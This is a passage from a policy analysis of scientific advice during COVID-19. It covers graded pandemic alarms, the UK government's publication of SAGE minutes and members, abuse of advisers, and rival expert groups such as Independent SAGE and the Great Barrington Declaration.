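For a dangerous respiratory virus, the imbalance is probably much larger than nine to one. The 2009 alarm, which critics called false, led governments to spend money on vaccine that went unused and damaged WHO's credibility somewhat, whereas COVID-19 killed millions of people. This is a strong argument for early alarms, but two things weaken it.

*L* includes only the harm that an earlier alarm would have prevented. Since most governments did little in the weeks after 30 January 2020, a declaration on 22 January might have saved few lives. False alarms also do harm beyond their immediate financial cost. People may ignore the next warning. Countries that expect trade bans, like those on pork in 2009, may hesitate to report their next outbreak, and WHO would then learn of it later.

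The formula also explains why grading the alarm could help. Sharing virus samples, preparing tests and drafting plans for drug trials cost little, so they are worth starting at a probability of 1% or 2%. Closing schools or buying vaccine for a whole population requires a much higher probability. If a single alarm sets off all of these measures, advisers will tend to wait until the evidence justifies the most expensive. With several levels, each tied to its own actions, they can recommend the cheap measures immediately.

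Grading has that benefit only if the levels lead to different actions, and the six phases mostly did not. Grading also doesn't require a longer official scale. In 2009, reporting spread and severity separately would have helped more.

Researchers could test whether experts give advice faster when they can raise a graded alarm instead of a yes-or-no one. They could show panels of experts only the evidence available on a given day in past outbreaks, including some that faded away, and randomly assign each panel one type of alarm. If grading works, the graded panels should warn earlier about the outbreaks that became serious without warning more often about the others. Health officials who had not seen the evidence could then read each warning and say what they would do, since an earlier warning is of little use if officials would ignore it.

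The Ebola epidemic could provide evidence from real decisions. WHO asked every country to report each quarter, in a standard format, on how far it had followed the May recommendations. If grading influences governments, countries rated at high risk should have done more, and sooner, than those rated at low risk. Congo's neighbours had reason to prepare regardless of WHO's rating, so the most informative comparison would be between countries with similar travel links to the outbreak but different ratings.

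## Publishing SAGE's members, minutes and evidence

People are more likely to act on a warning if they trust the experts behind it, and in early 2020 the British public did not know who those experts were. Much like WHO's Emergency Committee, SAGE customarily released its minutes, evidence and members' names only after an emergency had ended. This caused little trouble in short emergencies, such as the Zika outbreak of 2016 and the near collapse of the Toddbrook reservoir dam in 2019, both cited in the Government Office for Science's *Government publishes SAGE minutes*. But SAGE met about COVID-19 until February 2022, so under the old custom the public would have waited almost two years to read its advice on the first lockdown.

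### How the government came to publish

Vallance told Hallett that SAGE's minutes should have been public "from the very beginning", but the decision belonged to the Cabinet Office. Keeping them confidential was customary, and officials were also worried about security and wanted ministers to be able to consider their options in private. With the Cabinet Office's approval, GO-Science released a first batch of evidence papers on 20 March 2020 and a second on 30 March, but it still withheld the minutes and members' names.

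Vallance at first defended keeping the names secret, arguing that it shielded members "from lobbying and other forms of unwanted influence", according to the BMJ's *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*. Rob Weissman, president of the American campaign group Public Citizen, replied that companies always know who is advising a government, so secrecy hides the names only from the public. The H1N1 pandemic supports his point, since Cohen and Carter had easily identified three members of WHO's secret Emergency Committee.

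On 24 April the Guardian published a list of 23 people who had attended SAGE, including the Prime Minister's adviser Dominic Cummings. Labour and two senior Conservative MPs called for more openness. *Calls to publish SAGE attendee list rejected amid row over Cummings's role* (Honeycombe-Foster, 2020) reported that Dominic Raab, the Foreign Secretary, who had been standing in for Johnson, refused on 27 April to name members because this might expose them to "pressure" and "undue influence". The same day, Vallance told journalists that he had come to think the government should publish names sooner. He offered to release the names of members who were willing, according to the BMJ's *Covid-19*.

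The first official list of SAGE's members came out on 4 May. It had 50 names and was incomplete, according to *No 10 facing fresh calls for transparency over Sage pandemic advice*, an article on the website of INGSA, an international network for government science advice. That day, James Wilsdon, who studies research policy at the University of Sheffield, said transparency "must now become the default operating mode", in a comment quoted by CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge.

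On 29 May, while SAGE was still meeting, GO-Science published the minutes of the group's first 34 meetings on COVID-19. This and earlier releases made more than 100 evidence papers public.

### What stayed hidden

GO-Science held back the minutes of meetings after 7 May because ministers were still considering the advice in them. It also removed many officials' names from the minutes it did publish. For the 7 May meeting, it withheld the names of one of 31 experts and four of seven observers and officials, according to Research Professional News' *Officials attending advisory committee meetings remain shrouded in secrecy*. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, GO-Science's director at the time, recalls that all the participants had agreed to be named. The withheld expert's name suggests that at least one had not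 agreed, or that someone else objected.

Publication soon became routine. By 30 April 2021 GO-Science had released 684 papers and minutes, according to *The Government’s Response to the Science and Technology Committee report* (2021). GO-Science aimed to publish about two weeks after each meeting and was sometimes much quicker. SAGE met on Thursday 18 February 2021, and the minutes and 19 papers came out the following Monday, with the government's plan for lifting the third lockdown.

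The Science and Technology Committee, a group of MPs, had asked for the minutes to give the department and job title of each junior official whose name GO-Science removed. This would have shown readers which parts of government had heard the debate, without exposing anyone to abuse. The government replied that removing junior officials' names followed data protection principles, and promised only to consider changes in a later review.

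The MPs also asked for the advice Vallance and Whitty had given to the Prime Minister and COBR. The government replied that it might have to stay confidential so that advisers could speak frankly. That left a large gap in the public record, because Vallance and Whitty used those private briefings to convey the range of scientific opinion that the minutes omitted.

Other parts of the UK made different choices, which Hallett compared.

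| Advisory group | Minutes | Advice and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Published from 29 May 2020, then usually within two weeks | First papers on 20 March 2020 |
| Scottish Government Covid-19 Advisory Group | Short summaries from the start, full minutes from 2 November 2020 | Papers to government published only twice |
| Welsh technical advisory groups | Nearly all documents published from May 2020 | Nearly all documents published from May 2020 |
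| Northern Ireland's Strategic Intelligence Group | Never published or sent to the Executive, Northern Ireland's government | Not routinely published |

### What outsiders could check

At its eighth meeting, in February 2020, SAGE concluded that tracing infected people's contacts would "no longer be useful" once the virus was spreading steadily in the UK. Public Health England could then handle only five cases a week. When the minutes came out, Devi Sridhar, a public health professor at the University of Edinburgh, objected that other countries had expanded their tracing enormously. She said even war-torn parts of Africa had coped with 25,000 contacts during Ebola outbreaks, according to Research Professional News' *Sage minutes reveal ‘lack of urgency, need for transparency’*.

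Her two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts cases and the other counts contacts, and a single case can have dozens of contacts. But her objection still matters, because ministers needed to know whether contact tracing was unable to control a virus that spreads this way or whether the health agency was just too small. Hiring more staff would help only in the second case. Outsiders could have raised this in February, when there was still time to hire, but they could not read the minutes until about eleven weeks after the UK had given up containment.

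Sridhar also noticed how many times SAGE had met to discuss the evidence on face masks. She thought the debates would have suited normal times, but that in a crisis putting off a decision amounts to deciding not to act. This criticism of how SAGE worked would have been hard to make from a short summary of its conclusions.

Published minutes also help readers judge SAGE's critics. Sir David King, the former Chief Scientific Adviser, said that scientists had known "very early on" that cases were doubling every three to four days. The minutes of 28 January 2020 support him on this point, as they put the outbreak's doubling time at three to four days. Readers can therefore ask why Whitty's paper of 18 March still assumed five to six days.

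These criticisms came from specialists who already distrusted the response, and none shows that publication changed SAGE's advice. John Ashton, a former regional director of public health, thought releasing the minutes straight after each meeting would have won the government more trust. GO-Science could test the scientific benefit of publication by listing the corrections that outsiders sent after May 2020 and recording which led a sub-group to revise a paper.

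### Abuse of advisers

GO-Science had feared that publication would bring its scientists more abuse, and Wainwright told the Inquiry that it did. His staff had to arrange counselling, security advice and help with the media. Vallance described newspaper photographers waiting outside advisers' houses. In June 2021 two men harassed and assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed police protection for nine months. Nguyen-Van-Tam told Hallett that people had threatened to cut his family's throats, and that police had asked the family in the middle of the night to move out for a few days.

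Scientists elsewhere had similar experiences. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists in 20 countries who had commented publicly on COVID-19. Of these, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% death threats, according to *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse*, a 2025 study. Times Higher Education put the share who reported emotional or psychological distress at more than 40%. A journalist who worked on the subject for *Nature* wrote in The Medical Republic's *Scientists endure a pandemic of abuse* that many scientists had become reluctant to speak in public.

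*Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reported that 64% of 359 doctors, biomedical scientists and trainees surveyed in the United States in 2022 said they had been harassed on social media over their comments on the pandemic. In a survey of American doctors in early 2019, 23% said they had been attacked on social media. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the 2022 survey recruited people through Twitter, where those who had suffered abuse were easier to reach and had more reason to reply.

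These surveys cover people who had spoken in public, so none of them measures what happens when a government publishes a list of advisers. Televised press conferences would have made Whitty and Nguyen-Van-Tam famous whether or not SAGE's minutes came out. Sridhar, who found those minutes "incredibly useful", was an adviser to the Scottish Government. Her group published almost none of its papers, but she still received death threats, and she told Hallett that she did not know whether she would serve again. Her case suggests that keeping papers secret does little to protect an adviser who is already well known.

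Wainwright may still be right about members who never appeared on television. GO-Science could check this by comparing how often these members reported abuse before and after it named them.

At the hearing, Hallett asked whether the government could publish each adviser's specialism without the name, and Wainwright thought that might be a good compromise. Allyson Pollock could have seen from the specialisms alone that most of the Public Health England staff at SAGE were microbiologists. But without names, readers could not have matched advisers to the financial interests in the government's published register. In a small field such as epidemic modelling, colleagues and journalists could also have guessed many of the names.

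### Publishing only the scientific advice

Wainwright thought publication was right, but he described two other drawbacks. One was that ministers had less time to decide, because the public would soon know what SAGE had told them. He said ministers managed. Hallett's remedy of early publication would add to this pressure, but it would also give the government a reason to prepare its explanation.

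The other was that Parliament and the media saw the scientific advice but little of the economic or operational advice, which in his view unbalanced the debate. Economic concerns weighed heavily when the government eased restrictions in the summer of 2020, but the public could not read the economic analysis. Even SAGE's members were sometimes puzzled to see ministers depart from published advice, and had no way to find out why.

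Only at the end of November 2020 did ministers release an assessment of what England's regional restrictions were doing to health, the economy and society. By then the government had been releasing SAGE's papers for eight months. Wainwright proposed that the government publish more of the advice it received from sources other than SAGE.

### Whether the minutes became more guarded

In a comment for the Science Media Centre in April 2020, Jennifer Cole, an anthropologist at Royal Holloway, University of London, told SAGE's critics that confidentiality helped scientists from different disciplines to speak frankly. On this view, if committee members know that journalists will soon read the minutes, they will hold back their doubts, or officials will leave those doubts out of the minutes.

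There is little sign that this happened. The minutes never attributed remarks to individuals, so publishing them did not reveal who had said what. Hallett criticised them for omitting minority opinions but did not blame publication. The minutes from February and March 2020 have the same fault, and the people writing them had no reason to expect anyone outside government to read them soon. SAGE began giving formal confidence ratings on 4 February 2020 and was still using them, if irregularly, that November, when publication was routine.

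A proper test would compare the minutes from before and after 29 May 2020, counting how often they record low confidence or disagreement. The comparison would need care, because scientists' uncertainty also fell as the evidence improved. The secretariat's rough notes, if they survive, would be more informative, since researchers could check them against the minutes to see what officials had left out. Even the notes would miss any franker remarks that scientists saved for private conversations with Vallance and Whitty.

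### Experiments on candour and trust

Governments also worry that people will lose trust in experts who admit how little they know. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) gave about 1,120 people a short text containing a number. Some saw the number alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that it was uncertain. Participants then rated how uncertain and how reliable the number was, and how much they trusted the writers.

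Readers noticed the uncertainty. Which version they read explained about a fifth of the variation in how uncertain they thought the number was, a large effect for an experiment of this kind. But across five experiments, trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed the uncertainty in words. This favours publishing ranges over vague warnings that an estimate might be wrong.

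Other researchers have found a larger loss of trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a 2023 study, describes earlier results as mixed. In one experiment on COVID-19, people who saw a forecast of future deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. The researchers concluded that candour "comes at a cost of eroding public confidence". The results may differ because Van der Bles and colleagues used facts about the present, while a wide range in a forecast of deaths may sound more like an admission that scientists do not know what is coming. SAGE had to give both estimates of the present and forecasts.

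Openness is also difficult when the news is bad. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a COVID-19 vaccine, described either in vague, reassuring terms or with its good or bad features stated openly. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. A health minister who needs people to accept a measure this week may therefore be tempted to hide its drawbacks, but vague reassurance did not make participants more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

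All these experiments tested short messages. Few members of the public read a committee's minutes, and most learned about SAGE's through journalists, who pored over each release, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. A more realistic test would give people news reports about a committee's advice, with or without its recorded doubts, and later tell them that the advice had changed. A confident estimate may win more trust at first but lose more if it turns out to be wrong, as many early estimates do in an emergency.

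### The Inquiry's recommendation and the government's reply

Hallett's fourth recommendation was that the UK's four governments publish technical advice "at the earliest opportunity" during the most serious emergencies, along with the minutes of expert groups. She included economic and social advice, which would meet Wainwright's complaint. Governments could withhold material for good reasons such as national security, personal safety or commercial confidentiality. Her fifth recommendation was for standard terms of appointment that give advisers access to support and security advice, and pay when the work takes them away from their jobs.

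The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with her recommendations in its March 2026 reply. GO-Science said it already gave SAGE's participants wellbeing support and security advice, and that it would review their terms by 2027. It also said it would write guidance on when to compensate universities and other employers for participants' time.

The reply on publication was weaker. Much of it was about other things, such as a website on how households can prepare for emergencies. Guidance from 2024 already stated that SAGE's papers and minutes would be published "as and when appropriate", and GO-Science now promised to try to publish them as soon as practicable. The government did not specifically commit to publishing economic advice.

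It also kept a broad power to withhold advice. Ministers would weigh the risks of publishing against the nature of the emergency, the "maturity of the technical advice" and public opinion. They might hold advice back if something new about the emergency meant that sharing it could do harm. In March 2020 the virus was new and the advice was immature, so ministers could have used these grounds to keep all of SAGE's minutes secret. Public opinion is a particularly poor reason to withhold advice, because a government has most to gain from hiding it when its decisions are unpopular.

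The government has reason to be cautious about publication. For example, publishing advisers' warning that a medicine may run short could lead people to hoard it and cause the shortage. But delaying publication would usually be enough to prevent such harm. Ministers could withhold the paper for a fixed number of weeks, and announce that they had withheld it and when they would publish it.

GO-Science is well placed to collect the missing evidence on both the harms and the benefits of openness. It is already refreshing its register of experts, and could ask those who decline to join whether they are afraid of being named. That would show how much expertise SAGE loses by being open. To measure the benefit, GO-Science could randomly choose which of SAGE's less sensitive papers to publish within two days and which after two weeks, then count the errors outsiders found in each group before ministers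 had acted on the advice.

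## Rival expert groups in COVID-19

Some scientists went beyond checking SAGE's papers and gave their own advice. Independent SAGE thought the UK government was doing too little to stop the virus, while the Great Barrington Declaration, a statement of October 2020, said most governments were doing too much. Both addressed the public directly, so within a few months people heard opposite advice from well-qualified scientists.

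### Independent SAGE

Independent SAGE held its first meeting on 4 May 2020 and streamed it live on YouTube. Sir David King, the chair, asked everyone to introduce themselves because "we don't all know each other", according to the group's published transcript. The group had twelve other members, including Anthony Costello, a global health professor who had worked at WHO, and Susan Michie, a psychologist who also advised the government through SPI-B. The members worked unpaid, and supporters paid the running costs through a crowdfunding page that opened in late June.

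King wanted to show the public what a scientific committee does, and he partly succeeded. Members answered questions from journalists and viewers at regular online meetings, with no minister present. But CRASSH noted that viewers could not watch the group write its reports. They therefore saw less of its deliberations than its name suggested.

Independent SAGE's *Overall Strategy Recommendations To The Government*, published later that month, set out conditions for relaxing social distancing. The group wanted the government to suppress the virus by continuing to drive infections down, instead of managing its spread. In July it called for a "Zero COVID" UK, an aim the government never adopted.

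On 22 May 2020, Independent SAGE advised against reopening England's schools on 1 June and estimated that waiting two more weeks would halve the risk to pupils. The government still reopened primary schools to three year groups on 1 June. Public Health England later counted 55 outbreaks in schools and nurseries that summer term, a small number for a whole country, and found them more often where the virus was common locally. The reopening therefore did little visible harm, although most pupils were still at home. The link between outbreaks and local infection levels also supports the group's reasoning that infections should fall before schools reopen.

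The group also wanted local public health teams, instead of national call centres, to trace infected people's contacts. In August the government cut the national tracing workforce from 18,000 to 12,000 and assigned some of the remaining staff to work with councils. This partly met the group's recommendation, but councils had been asking for the same thing, and it is impossible to say whose request influenced the government.

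King also claimed some credit for SAGE's new openness, and Research Professional News' *Former chief scientist David King says the government seems to be listening* reported his view that his group was making government more open. The government published the first official list of SAGE's members on the day the group first met, which he did not think was a coincidence. The group may have affected the date, but Vallance had already offered to release the names.

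The similar names of SAGE and Independent SAGE caused confusion. On 22 May Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, tweeted that SAGE had concluded that 1 June was too soon to open schools, but the conclusion was Independent SAGE's. She tried to clarify and then deleted the tweets. Broadcasters also introduced members of Independent SAGE as members of SAGE.

### The charge of campaigning

The Daily Mail called the group a left-wing cabal the day after it formed. According to *Normal Island*, a study of the group's public statements, Labour's health spokesman, Jonathan Ashworth, sometimes appeared at its briefings, and a television presenter asked Michie whether her membership of the Communist Party of Britain had influenced her analysis.

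King answered that scientists' political beliefs were irrelevant because their job was to give scientific advice, and ministers would decide. He also rejected the word "rival" and said the group was supplementing SAGE's advice. In *More transparent scientific advice on coronavirus measures should help the government*, Rutter acknowledged that King was easy to dismiss as a former adviser reluctant to leave the stage, but thought ministers should welcome the wider range of advice.

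The group's choice of subjects is a better reason for concern than its members' party membership, which has no bearing on whether an estimate is right. In late May 2020, Lucas, Davey and colleagues, who led five opposition parties or their groups in Parliament, asked the group to comment on recent headlines, which were mostly about whether Dominic Cummings had broken the lockdown rules. King consulted his colleagues and replied with the example of the Dutch prime minister, who had obeyed the rules by not visiting his dying mother in her care home. This reply was not scientific advice, though many people would agree with the criticism it implied.

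Recommending either suppression or fewer restrictions required a value judgement about lost schooling and income, as well as a scientific judgement.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

The American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, hosted a meeting of lockdown critics in October 2020. Three of them, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, signed the *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) there on 4 October. Its co-signers included Simon Wood, the statistician who argued that infections had begun to fall before the UK's first lockdown.

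By 7 October almost 6,300 people had signed as medical practitioners or public health scientists, according to The BMJ. Nobody had checked who they were. PolitiFact described how a British broadcaster found "Dr. Johnny Bananas" among them. The number of signatures is poor evidence for or against the proposal, and so is the sponsor's dislike of government restrictions. The argument itself has four steps:

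1. Lockdowns do lasting harm, for example through missed childhood vaccinations, fewer cancer screenings and closed schools, and the poor and the young suffer most.
2. The old and infirm are more than a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young.
3. Every population eventually reaches herd immunity, which the authors defined as the point at which the rate of new infections is stable. A vaccine can help but is not essential.
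4. Governments should therefore let people at low risk live normally and become immune through infection, while protecting those at high risk until herd immunity protects them too.

The Great Barrington Declaration called its proposal focused protection. Care homes would use staff who had already had the virus, test everyone else often and move staff around less. Retired people living at home would have their groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. Schools, restaurants and theatres would open.

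The care home measures made sense under any strategy. The first step is also hard to dispute, though an uncontrolled epidemic would have disrupted hospitals and schools as well. It is harder to get from the second and third steps to the fourth.

### Could governments have protected the vulnerable?

An epidemic stops growing when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If people mix evenly and each infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, this happens once a share 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. SAGE's secretariat used an *R* of 2.4, which gives a share of 58%, or about 39 million people in the UK. Antibody tests suggested that about 6% of people in England had caught the virus by July 2020. If the same share had caught it across the UK, about 35 million more infections would have been needed to reach 58%.

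If 35 million younger people had been infected and one in a thousand of them had died, there would have been 35,000 deaths even with no infections among older people. The UK had about 12 million people aged 65 or over. If the protection had failed for a tenth of them, and 5% of those infected had died, there would have been another 60,000 deaths. These are round numbers, not a forecast, but the number of deaths would have depended heavily on how well the protection worked.

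Gupta thought the threshold could be lower because some people are less susceptible than others, so the virus runs out of people who are easily infected sooner. But in a note to the government that September, she wrote that scientists could not measure how close the country was to reaching it. A government following her advice would not have known how many more infections to expect.

The thousandfold difference in risk is real, but it is between the oldest and youngest people. The risk of death rises roughly tenfold for every twenty years of age, so a 60-year-old has about a tenth of the risk of an 80-year-old and a hundred times that of a 20-year-old. Whatever age threshold a government chooses, many people just below it are still in danger. Some older people also live with grandchildren or are looked after by carers who travel by bus. The Declaration said that measures for multigenerational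 households were well within the abilities of public health professionals, but did not list them.

In 2020 the UK tried to protect people with certain serious illnesses by asking them to "shield", which meant staying at home and avoiding contact. Helen Snooks and colleagues at Swansea University later compared people in Wales who were told to shield with the rest of the population. They found recorded infections in 5.9% of shielded people and 5.7% of everyone else. Shielded people probably took more tests, because they went to hospital more often, so the policy may have worked better than these figures suggest. The result is still discouraging for a plan that needed to protect far more people while the virus spread freely around them.

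### Immunity and the arrival of vaccines

In mid-October, 80 researchers published a reply, the *John Snow Memorandum* (2020), named after the doctor who traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump. Deepti Gurdasani of Queen Mary University of London coordinated it, and the Lancet published it as *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*. The memorandum called the herd immunity approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". It argued that no country had confined an uncontrolled outbreak to one part of society, that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, and that there was no evidence that infection gave lasting immunity.

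The last point was too pessimistic about the following months. In January 2021 Public Health England reported that health workers in its study who had already had the virus were 83% less likely to catch it for at least five months. But the Declaration's strategy depended on immunity lasting longer than that and protecting against new variants. Researchers estimated from blood donations that 76% of people in the Brazilian city of Manaus had been infected by October 2020, well above the usual threshold for herd immunity, yet the city's hospitals ran out of oxygen in January 2021. The estimate may have been too high, since blood donors are not typical of the population. A new variant had also appeared. Either explanation would make it harder for a government to judge when it could safely stop protecting people.

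Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff replied to critics of the Declaration that herd immunity was not a strategy but the point the epidemic would reach under any policy, and that the only choice was how much harm people suffered on the way. *The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience*, a 2025 review, makes the same point. The three also denied that they wanted to let the virus spread without protecting anyone. This fairly corrects how some opponents described them, but it does not answer the objection that the protection would fail.

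Whether people are exposed to the virus before or after vaccination also makes a great difference. The Memorandum expected vaccines "within the coming months". Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who had co-signed the Declaration, wrote in *Covid-19* that a vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous harm to society. Pfizer announced its trial results on 9 November, five weeks after the Declaration. By mid-February 2021 the UK had offered a first dose to everyone aged 70 or over, to care home residents and to people who had been shielding. Governments therefore had to limit infections for about nineteen weeks after the Declaration before most of the people at greatest risk had some protection.

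In early October 2020, nobody could be sure that the vaccines would work. *The COVID-19 pandemic*, an article from April 2021, accepts that if they had failed, the case for focused protection would have become stronger with each month of restrictions. But there was good reason to wait, because several vaccines were already in their final trials and deaths from early infection could not be undone if one of them worked.

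Scientific journals were too slow to referee the argument between supporters of the Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum. Paul McKeigue, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who had co-signed the Declaration, sent the Lancet a reply to the Memorandum on 25 October 2020 (McKeigue, 2020). The editors told him they would wait until 15 November before collating the replies, and Pfizer announced its vaccine trial results before then.

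### The NIH emails

On 8 October 2020 Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious diseases institute, about the Great Barrington Declaration. Collins described it as a proposal from "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down of its premises". The American Institute for Economic Research obtained the emails under freedom of information law, and they became public in December 2021.

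It is normal for a scientist to ask for a published rebuttal of premises he disputes, and the Declaration's premises had serious faults. But Collins ran the NIH, the world's largest public funder of medical research. A young epidemiologist who partly agreed with Kulldorff and needed an NIH grant had reason to keep quiet after Collins dismissed such views as fringe, both in the emails and in the press that month. The emails do not show that he threatened anyone's funding. In 2023 Collins said that public health officials had attached infinite value to stopping the disease and none to the disruption of people's lives, which is close to the Declaration's main complaint.

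The wider dispute is about whether officials and companies silenced the critics. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a 2025 paper, argues that governments dropped their existing pandemic plans and dismissed alternatives without seriously considering them. Twitter placed Bhattacharya on a list that stopped his posts from trending. He and Kulldorff joined a lawsuit that accused the US government of pressing social media companies to remove views like theirs. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

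The Declaration's three authors met Alex Azar, the US health secretary, the day after they signed it. The evidence of suppression is therefore stronger for online debate, and perhaps for junior scientists who never spoke up, than for the three authors' access to government.

People on both sides of the dispute went on to lead US health agencies. The Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH in March 2025, and in February 2026 he also became acting head of the CDC. Rochelle Walensky, who had signed the Memorandum, led the CDC from January 2021. Presidents chose both, so neither appointment is evidence of who was right in October 2020.

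### Johnson's meeting with dissenters, 20 September 2020

On a Sunday evening two weeks before the Declaration, British Prime Minister Boris Johnson joined a video call with official advisers and critics on whether the government should "intervene now and if so, how". The briefing pack, *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), lists Vallance, Whitty, John Edmunds and Angela McLean from the official side. The outsiders were Gupta, Carl Heneghan and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist.

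Gupta proposed that the government first compare the risks of COVID-19 and influenza, and take extraordinary measures only if COVID-19 was deadlier. The virus had already killed more than 41,000 people in the UK despite a lockdown, which should have been enough to show that it was. In a fuller copy of his note released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Heneghan called recent responses out of proportion to the threat. He thought cases were rising somewhat in line with the usual autumn increase in respiratory infections. He also asked for a minister for care homes and 20% more care home staff.

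Tegnell said the government should intervene, and he called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing. He favoured measures that people would accept for a long time, aimed at places such as restaurants and care homes.

SAGE met the next day. According to *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), infections could be doubling in as little as seven days, and reversing the rise would take a package of measures. The Office for National Statistics was testing a random sample of households, so its figures did not depend on how many people came forward for a test. It estimated that about 117,000 people in England had the virus in late September and about 568,000 four weeks later, a doubling roughly every 13 days. Infections grew more slowly than SAGE had feared, perhaps because of new restrictions, but the rise was still more than an ordinary autumn increase.

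McLean could not remember Johnson saying anything in response to the call for a short lockdown, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. He later rejected that advice, but the order of events does not show that the dissenters persuaded him. Hallett cites the meeting as an example of decision-makers actively seeking another view. She also found that Heneghan had attended Cabinet Office discussions as early as April and kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November.

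Inviting critics was sensible, particularly because SAGE's minutes left out dissent. But Johnson struggled with doubling times and was poorly equipped to judge between Heneghan and Edmunds in one evening, the situation Nguyen-Van-Tam had warned about. The chair could have helped by asking each scientist to write down how many people they expected to be infected, or in hospital, on 4 and 18 October. Within two weeks, Johnson would have had some evidence of whose view of the epidemic was more accurate.

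### Effects on news coverage and trust

Rival expert groups formed whether official advice favoured more restrictions or fewer. In Sweden, where the authorities imposed fewer restrictions, about 40 doctors and scientists formed the Science Forum COVID-19, which drew attention to issues such as face masks and airborne spread, according to *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*.

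Journalists did not always check who the critics were. *Misinformation and de-contextualization* examines a March 2020 open letter in which more than 2,000 people asked the Swedish government for stronger measures. Foreign newspapers and magazines presented the signatories as doctors, scientists and professors. The six main authors were professors, but none worked in public health, and many of the other signatories were students.

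It is less clear that critics crowd out official advice. *Dealing with dissent from the medical ranks* traces four prominent critics in Norway, who appeared in 249 news stories in 2020. The national public health institute was mentioned alongside COVID-19 more than 100,000 times in coverage from March to December. The two totals measure different things, but the gap is very large. The critics got most of their attention in March and April, though they did annoy infection control specialists enough to provoke a newspaper article against them.

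These studies are about coverage and leave open whether hearing a rival group makes people trust scientists less or ignore the rules. An experiment could show people three versions of the same official advice: alone, with a rival group attacking it, or with the official committee explaining the disagreement. Researchers would then ask what people understood and whom they trusted, and follow up a few weeks later on what they had done. If the third version informs people as well as the second and reduces trust less, governments should record dissent inside the committee and would have less need for a rival group outside it.

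Most of the documents needed to test whether rival groups correct official advice already exist. Independent SAGE published dated reports, SAGE published its minutes, and the scientists who wrote the Declaration published and spoke often. Someone with no part in the dispute could extract every claim specific enough to check, hide who made it, and have other scientists score it against what happened. They should include forgotten claims, because both sides now remember mainly the ones they got right.

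## "Following the science" and the line between advisers and ministers

By the time Johnson heard from dissenting scientists in September 2020, his government had been telling the public for months that it was "following the science". Hallett found the phrase, or a version of it, in 15 of the 30 press conferences the UK government held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase suggests that scientists find the answer and ministers carry it out. Formally, SAGE advised and ministers decided, but they often had only days to do so, and each took on parts of the other's role.

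### Objections to the phrase, and its defenders

Alex Thomas, who gave the Inquiry expert evidence on how governments make decisions, called the phrase "very damaging". He thought ministers used it as a "shield" when a decision was unpopular. Voters who believe scientists decided to close schools will not hold the minister responsible. They may also turn on the scientists, and Hallett thought the phrase might have contributed to the abuse of advisers.

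The advisers also disliked the phrase. Whitty called it a misunderstanding, because ministers also considered economic, diplomatic and practical matters, and he thought they were right to. Vallance assumed that ministers had wanted to show they were listening, but said the phrase "elided the advice with the policy".

Other critics objected that "following the science" implied a single, fixed science. SAGE's statements combined several opinions, and its advice changed as data came in. When a rule said to come from science changes, people may conclude that someone made a mistake. While SAGE's minutes were still secret, the public also could not check what the science was.

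Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, rejected the charge that the phrase "following the science" made scientists bear too much responsibility. He told the Inquiry that scientists offered information as advice, which politicians considered before deciding. Jason Leitch, Scotland's National Clinical Director, defended the phrase as true. Swann may well be right about what happened in the meetings, but the critics' complaint is about what the public heard. Arlene Foster, who led the government in which Swann served, called following the science "something of a comfort blanket for society". It could comfort people only if they thought the science had largely settled the matter.

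Mark Drakeford, the First Minister of Wales, tried to say that science "informed" his decisions, and Hallett prefers that wording. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, went further on 23 April 2020, telling the public that the science would never be exact and that ministers would therefore have to make careful judgments. Changing the wording does little unless ministers also give their other reasons. Researchers could test this by announcing the same decision to different groups as "following the science", as "informed by the science" or with a list of the reasons, then asking each group who made the decision and whom they would blame if it failed.

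### Did ministers follow SAGE in early 2020?

Robert Evans, a sociologist at Cardiff University, checked the government's claim to be "following the science" in *SAGE advice and political decision-making* (2021) by looking at how long ministers took to act once SAGE had reached a conclusion. He read the minutes of SAGE's 18 meetings between 22 January and 23 March 2020 alongside ten government press conferences and briefings from the same weeks. He did not interview anyone, because the scientists were busy with the second wave. Vallance and Whitty may have told ministers about some conclusions before they appeared in the minutes, so the real delays could be longer than those Evans found.

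| Measure | SAGE's advice | Government announcement |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate | 5 March: start within one to two weeks | 12 March |
| Their households isolate too | 13 March: as soon as practically possible | 16 March |
| More social distancing | 16 March: as soon as possible | 16 March |
| Schools close | 18 March: most effective if early | 18 March |
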